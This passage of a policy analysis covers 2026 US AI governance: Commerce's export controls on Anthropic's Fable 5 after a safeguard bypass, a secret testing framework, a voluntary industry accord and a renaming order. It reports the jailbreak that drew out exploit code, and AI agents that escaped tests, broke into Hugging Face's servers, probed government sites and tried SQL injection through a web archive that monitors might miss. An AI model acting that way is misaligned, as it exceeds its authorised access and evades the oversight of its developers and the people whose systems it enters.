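These centres would be independent of the developers, but less so of the government. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They could probably catch a technical error, such as a badly designed test, but would find it harder to resist a political decision to cover one company's model and leave out a rival's. The extra step would also take time from a window of at most 30 days, though the Federation considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

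Its second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order has no such criteria, although early access to a covered model may let one bank repair its systems weeks before a competitor learns of the danger. Frazier and Rozenshtein had listed this among the costs of the May draft because it lets officials help choose winners and losers. Published criteria would not end all favouritism, but a utility that officials rejected could compare itself with the ones they accepted. The criteria would also reveal nothing about the tests, so the reason for keeping the benchmark secret does not apply to them.

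## June to November 2026: export controls and the dispute over licensing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Officials had until 1 August to write the order's testing framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted both models under a separate power, the export control laws.

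### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

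Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The explanation emerged over the following days. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing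 the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down. But it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the government published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.

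Other explanations for the order circulated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Some people saw the order as part of the administration's older quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

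Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented by letting organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes wording that extended this permission to their foreign employees. The government did not publish the list or its criteria for choosing the organisations.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had been planning an open launch. About 20 organisations approved by the White House received access, and others had no way to apply, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI called the arrangement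 a "short-term step" in a statement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). RANE, a risk intelligence company, reported that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards makes the worldwide ban harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have gaps.

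OpenAI waited a little longer. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

### What Commerce can order by letter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department usually imposes licence requirements through public rules and lists. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can also use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without a public comment period.

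Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters are often a first step towards a public restriction. Controls on software such as encryption tools also predate the letter to Anthropic, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. The letter was new because it used these laws to control access to an AI model and treated every foreign national as a restricted customer.

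One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice, because the letter also covered people from every other country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

The other provision, a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better because it is not tied to a list of countries. But the Act provides for several agencies to identify such technologies together. The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. He said the law did not require one, S&P Global reported.

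### Whether using a model counts as an export

If an engineer in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague there, even in conversation, US law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country. This is called a "deemed export". The rule exists because people can take knowledge home with them. It does not apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents.

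This rule fits model weights fairly well, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers only send questions and receive answers. A control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein points out that it might even deny access to researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

To cut off ordinary users, Commerce needs to show that the model releases its technology to them when it answers their questions. Commerce's own rules make this difficult. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is also not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct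 the human-readable source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

Commerce could reply that using a language model reveals more of the underlying technology than using ordinary software does. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it can copy some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The argument has some force when applied to a laboratory that sends millions of queries, but much less when applied to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

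Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Anthropic would plainly be releasing such an answer to anyone who asked for it. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers, so Commerce would have to argue that Fable's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether they were.

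Anthropic might also have used an exemption for software that is already widely available. But the argument about release depends on Fable's users never having received the technology, which makes it hard to claim that Anthropic had already published it to them.

### What a court could decide

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a judge strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or poorly supported by evidence. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

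The federal appeals court in Washington applied this limit in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). A Chinese textile company had asked for an injunction after Commerce put it on a list of restricted foreign firms. The court ruled against the company, holding that it could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and had to show that Commerce had made an extreme error about the statute. Anthropic's best argument on the facts, that weaker models could do the same thing, would therefore have helped little in court. Its argument that remote access is not an export would have helped more, but Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce's reading was clearly wrong, not merely worse than its own.

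The only lawsuit over the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on a protection for "informational materials" in a separate emergency powers law. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

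As a result, no court has ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export, or whether a letter to one company can cover every foreigner. A future dispute could also end without a ruling. Commerce can impose a control quickly and withdraw it before a judge considers the case, and a developer that is losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

### A framework that companies could not photograph

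The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Companies had been able to comment on an earlier draft. On 4 August, officials showed the final version to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially relying on memory. An official told Axios that the unclassified status of such documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would learn the details.

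Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, which is a practical reason to treat open models differently but also a reason to test them before release. A developer could now avoid the review by releasing its model's weights publicly.

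Axios reported in September that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes real harm. In July, OpenAI's models had already escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and two outside research groups published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that the researchers now working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government tests for it.

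Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that had not been briefed might decline a review because they knew too little about it. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that members of Congress need to see the framework while they write their own rules.

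Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the text, the participants, the terms and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued on 1 September, after the agencies had produced nothing. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

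At the end of October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement reached in the lawsuit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, partly on national security grounds, according to Reed (2026), *White House withholds AI testing framework records*. The Act's main national security exemption covers only properly classified records, so the office would have to show that these records are classified, even though the framework itself is not. Otherwise it would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for internal deliberations.

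### Standard, authority and penalty

Critics on both the left and the right call all this de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's limited preview. It argues that the supposedly voluntary June order created a system of compulsory advance approval. Adam Conner makes a similar case from the left in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one. He repeated the argument in the legal publication Lawfare in October, so the two pieces are not independent sources.

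A licensing system normally has a standard for applicants, an authority that decides whether they meet it, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The administration's record on these three points is uneven.

It was not clear which agency a developer had to satisfy. Lutnick decided when foreigners could use Fable 5, officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6, and the administration cleared that model's general launch. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the June order gave Commerce only a consultative role in testing, yet ten days later Commerce made the most important decision. Congress has not given any of these agencies a general power to approve models, and the power Commerce used concerns foreigners. It affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that had verified its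 customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the government would have needed another law to stop it.

While the letter was in force, Anthropic faced penalties under the Act, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The legal duty began only with the letter, and nobody punished the company for releasing Fable 5 without a licence on 9 June. Two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best product overnight, OpenAI accepted the government's request to hold back GPT-5.6, though it never had a legal duty to do so. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, likewise treats the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of export controls. That threat may deter a developer more than a fine would, since customers who have built a business on a model may not come back after a sudden shutdown.

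The standard for approval is the weakest part of the process. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "diversion risks" and appropriate safeguards but gave no measure of either, judging by the passages in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The August framework defines which models need a review, but the administration has not published a rule for which ones pass.

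Anthropic's return also came with commitments to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, but the commitments still look much like licence conditions because they were made in exchange for permission. According to DW, which drew on a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

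"Licensing" therefore accurately describes Anthropic's eighteen days, at least for foreign users, because the company needed a licence. It also fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. The evidence that every frontier developer now needs approval is weaker. Only the release of a covered model over the government's objection would show whether the framework is voluntary, and no such case is publicly known. For now the government seems to have a discretionary power to recall models, and developers have begun asking permission because they fear a recall.

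### The administration's answer, and whether refusal is free

The administration's formal answer is that the framework is voluntary and that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. It presents the Fable letter as a separate response to a specific danger, under an existing statute. Sacks's account supports this view, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. In June, an unnamed senior official said of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

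This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the letter was meant to create a permanent system, but a less convincing one against the charge of arbitrary treatment. If other models were equally good at hacking and the government planned to leave them alone, it needed to explain why Anthropic was different.

Many people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation effectively barred agencies and government contractors from doing business with Anthropic. A federal judge found it an unconstitutional abuse of power and issued a preliminary injunction. According to EFF, the designation would otherwise have cost Anthropic hundreds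 of millions of dollars. The government kept fighting the case. After the Fable letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

The designation is evidence that refusing this administration can harm a company, even when a court later intervenes. It does not show that a developer would be punished for declining a safety test, since the quarrel was about military contracts, and the administration's allies have denied that the quarrel influenced Commerce. Anthropic had not refused testing, and in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to attack Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, it refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Other developers could reasonably conclude that taking part in tests does not protect a company that later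 refuses a government request.

### Too much power, or too few rules

Some critics oppose government control of releases under any procedure. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and that a newly discovered one is not a national security crisis. The institute fears a government "kill-switch" that officials could use whenever someone reported a flaw. RANE warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. On this view, publishing the rules would not help much, because developers would still need permission.

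Others, including Anthropic, accept the power but object to how officials used it. On the night it shut Fable down, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Transformer's newsletter article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this "the worst version" of it. The decision followed a tip from Amazon rather than a formal test, and came after customers had begun to rely on the product. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but criticised the lack of any standard.

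An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, suggests improving the procedure by putting the burden of proof on the government. Officials could keep a restriction in place only with a written decision and a finding validated by independent experts, and an order would lapse if they missed their deadlines. Courts could then review the decision. Under these rules, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence about Fable, and someone other than Anthropic would have compared the model with its rivals.

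R Street is probably right about Amazon's jailbreak, if Anthropic's tests are accurate. But its comparison with ordinary software is weaker for a model that could let an unskilled person break into a power company. Anthropic itself considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale in April. If such models exist, somebody has to decide who gets them. The stronger complaint about the June decision is that officials made it in secret, with no published test and little prospect of court review.

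The secrecy also encourages favouritism, or at least suspicion of it. Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that they have done so, but the public cannot check because it does not know who the trusted partners are.

### Letters and bills in Congress

Members of the House wrote to Commerce on 18 June, six days after the letter to Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls the action an apparently significant new use of export controls and raises questions about its effect on American competitiveness. Kessler faced questions at the July hearing. Several senators also asked the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress, but the framework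 was still secret in November.

The bipartisan Frontier Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework, reversing the June order's choice to put the NSA at the centre. Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member who co-sponsored the bill, argued that this work belongs in an agency where it "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A civilian agency could explain its decisions more openly, but it would still need the NSA's help with classified tests.

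The Center for American Progress sees the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, as early attempts to deal with the problems it describes. It wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed before the dispute began, could matter more to the next company that receives a letter, because it would strengthen Commerce's weakest legal argument without giving developers a standard to meet.

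Congress also has some leverage over the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Companies share information through it more readily because a 2015 law protects them from liability. A senior official conceded at the launch that if those protections were not renewed, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The protections had lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the stopgap bill the Senate passed in August 2026 would extend them only until 11 December.

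## September to December 2026: the company accord and the White House task force

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The agents did this during testing, according to *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it.

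OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta had also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The known intrusions on government websites look milder than the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described further episodes found in the records of two public web services. One was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. Agents had used it to send requests to government sites and retrieve the results. The researchers found two crude hacking attempts, both unsuccessful, against the U.S. Education Department's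 civil rights database and Library and Archives Canada. The first was a basic SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input, hoping the site will run them.

Agents had also probed sites belonging to the White House, the Justice Department and agencies in five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. Their data covers only traffic through those two services, so it cannot rule out worse incidents elsewhere.

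Trump's June order was poorly suited to accidents like these, in which agents misbehaved during their developers' own tests. The order dealt mainly with what attackers could do with a model, and the government's access to a model began only when its developer planned to release it.

### Why the White House chose a pledge

Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and they signed a voluntary agreement. He could have done more without going to Congress. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting duty, was in force until 11 December, so the Commerce Department could have required every frontier developer to answer questions about how it isolated models during testing. Agencies could also have asked for secure testing in their contracts.

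The administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach Vice President JD Vance praised, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Congress offered no alternative. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

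But doing nothing would have been awkward five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow development. A pledge let the President respond within days, while Biden's rule on labour agreements had taken 22 months from order to final text. The industry also had influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But donations may not have decided the matter, since the administration had opposed new AI rules from its first week.

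### Four layers of control

Trump published the agreement on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has a page of terms and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them.

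Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have "robust internal controls" that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned (whether it behaves as its developers intend), during training and after release. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

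Listed companies supervise their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditing firm and an audit committee of the board. However, financial auditors work to detailed published standards, while the signatories agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for frontier AI.

Under the accord, auditors assess a company's precautions, checking whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This task is narrower than some reports suggested. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, for example, describes the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Even the narrower check has limits. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitor raises an alarm whenever a test agent contacts a government website directly. But if the company never thought of agents reaching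 the same website through a web archive, the monitor could pass the audit and still miss them.

Board oversight may be the most useful part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from auditors and safety staff might have learned of those warnings even if the executives ignored them. Its value would depend on whether directors would overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model.

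None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or the government what the auditors found. The accord therefore requires less disclosure than California's SB 53, under which developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It goes further on outside assessment, which Illinois will not require until 2028. If a company wrote the accord's controls into the framework that California makes it publish and follow, that part of the pledge would have legal force, at least in California.

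The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", and committed to following the measures in the meantime. The clause sets no date or condition for this change. Still, a signatory would find it harder to argue later that compulsory outside audits are unworkable in principle.

### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but courts do not enforce a purely moral duty. American courts enforce a contract when each side gives something in return for the other's promise, but generally not if there are signs that the parties did not mean to create legal duties. Trump's signature does not make the accord law either, so a later President would have nothing to revoke. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

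A company that breaks the pledge could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has long treated broken public promises as deception. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Banks and software companies that buy from a signatory may choose its model partly because they believe the developer has its safety controls checked.

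The FTC would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. That would be fairly easy to show if a company announced that an independent auditor had assessed its controls when no auditor had. It would be much harder if the company had weak controls and called them "robust", since the accord does not define the word. A company that openly withdrew from the accord before dismissing its auditor would probably be safe, because customers would know it had left. A first case usually ends with an order to stop the deception, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order.

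The FTC might not want to bring a case. Its July proposal used the ban on deception against state AI laws, and Trump had just praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball considers the FTC's absence notable. But Trump was speaking of bad actors more generally, so the omission may mean little. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws.

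Private lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. A non-profit and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. They rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

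### "Accepting responsibility" or "a start"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, credited the President. In a post on X that Basu quotes, he described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord partly supports this description because it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. On this view, developers know their models best, and officials would struggle to write rules for systems that change every few months. Trump similarly told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex.

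Amodei, the signatory most worried about AI, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He had been calling for the industry to slow frontier development, and after the meeting he repeated that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called the agreement a start. The clause on future laws fits this reading better than Sacks's.

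Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether companies will remain cautious when a rival could gain by being less careful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center doubts that they will. He told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. The report about OpenAI's ignored warnings supports him. Publicity and lawsuits can still give companies a reason to be careful, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But those pressures mostly come after an accident, and the accord adds no penalty that would apply before one.

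### An order about a name

Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It places no duty on companies and creates no test or security standard.

The order also leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that "SI" in the order covers everything a federal statute already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence, although researchers normally reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human. The new usage is confusing,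 so Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The order could have legal effects later, because it directs Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had 60 days, until 28 November. Only Congress can adopt the proposal. A narrower definition could release some systems from existing duties, such as agencies' obligation to list their uses of AI, and a broader one could extend those duties.

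For now the problems are practical. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. NIST has said it is updating its communications to include the new term. A supplier may soon have to check whether "SI" in a tender means the same thing as "AI" in the underlying regulation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House on 29 September, Trump said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with a more modest job. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

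Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the FTC chairman. The other members Ruberry lists are Vance, the defence secretary, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sacks. Nobody on that list comes from the Commerce Department, although Commerce runs CAISI and had imposed the export controls on Anthropic. If Commerce was left out, that would be odd for a group meant to decide which parts of AI policy belong to the government, and it may reflect the department's earlier contest with the intelligence agencies over who should lead testing.

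Announcing the task force gave it no power over companies. Its members can use only the powers of their own offices, and Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate American businesses. The FTC, however, can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. If the commission voted to use that power, the task force could ask developers how often their agents had escaped from tests. Otherwise, it would depend largely on what the companies chose to disclose about their unreleased models.

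### If a developer found a weakness in encryption

The accord and the June order both let a company decide what to do with a dangerous discovery. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and it finds a mathematical weakness in the encryption that banks and browsers rely on. Neither document requires the developer to tell anyone, and the June order's period of government access would not begin unless the developer planned to release the model.

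The developer might well go to the government first anyway. A flaw in widely used mathematics does not embarrass the company that finds it, and reporting it responsibly would improve the company's reputation. Officials could then warn the operators of the most sensitive networks before the news became public. A compulsory system might do no better, particularly if it required developers to report only on dangers officials already knew about.

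But a disclosure of that kind would be weak evidence of how companies behave when the news is bad for them. A company that reports that its own agents attacked a government website risks lawsuits and demands for regulation. OpenAI did disclose such incidents in September, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

The developer in this example would also choose whom to tell and when. A bank that relied on the weak encryption would have no right to early warning under either document.

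## Labour-market reviews ordered from 2023 to 2026

Governments have responded to AI's effect on jobs mostly by ordering their own agencies to study it. These labour-market reviews are easy to order but hard to carry out, because employers hold most of the useful information and agencies can seldom make them share it. Officials are also free to ignore the findings.

### What Biden asked for within 180 days

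Section 6 of the 2023 order gave officials until 27 April 2024 to complete three main tasks. The President's Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's labour-market effects. The Labor Secretary had to report on how well agencies could support workers displaced by AI, and publish principles and best practices for employers.

According to the Federal Register, the report on displaced workers had to consider unemployment insurance, federal training programmes and "formerly operational" schemes. That phrase probably refers to Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who had lost their jobs because of imports. Congress let the Labor Department's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. Before then, officials investigated each claim and could subpoena the employer's records. If they found that imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs, the workers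 could get retraining and income support.

Section 6 created nothing comparable for AI. It gave the Council and the Department no new power to question employers, and no finding in either report would have released money or changed a rule. The order did not require anyone to publish the reports.

The Council of Economic Advisers published its first analysis in *The 2024 Economic Report of the President* (2024) on 21 March, five weeks before the deadline. A longer companion study followed in July.

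### How the Council scored occupations

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started with O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important 41 broad work activities are to each occupation. Following an earlier Pew Research Center study, the Council judged 16 of these activities highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly perform them or help with them. It then measured how much more important those 16 were to an occupation than the other 25.

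Some activities get high ratings in almost every job, so the Council first converted the ratings into standard deviations from the average across occupations. For example, if the 16 exposed activities in a clerical job are on average 0.3 standard deviations more important than usual, and the other 25 are 0.1 less important, the job's exposure score is the difference, 0.4. The Council called the top quarter of occupations, those scoring about 0.25 or more, "highly exposed". They employed about 20 per cent of American workers.

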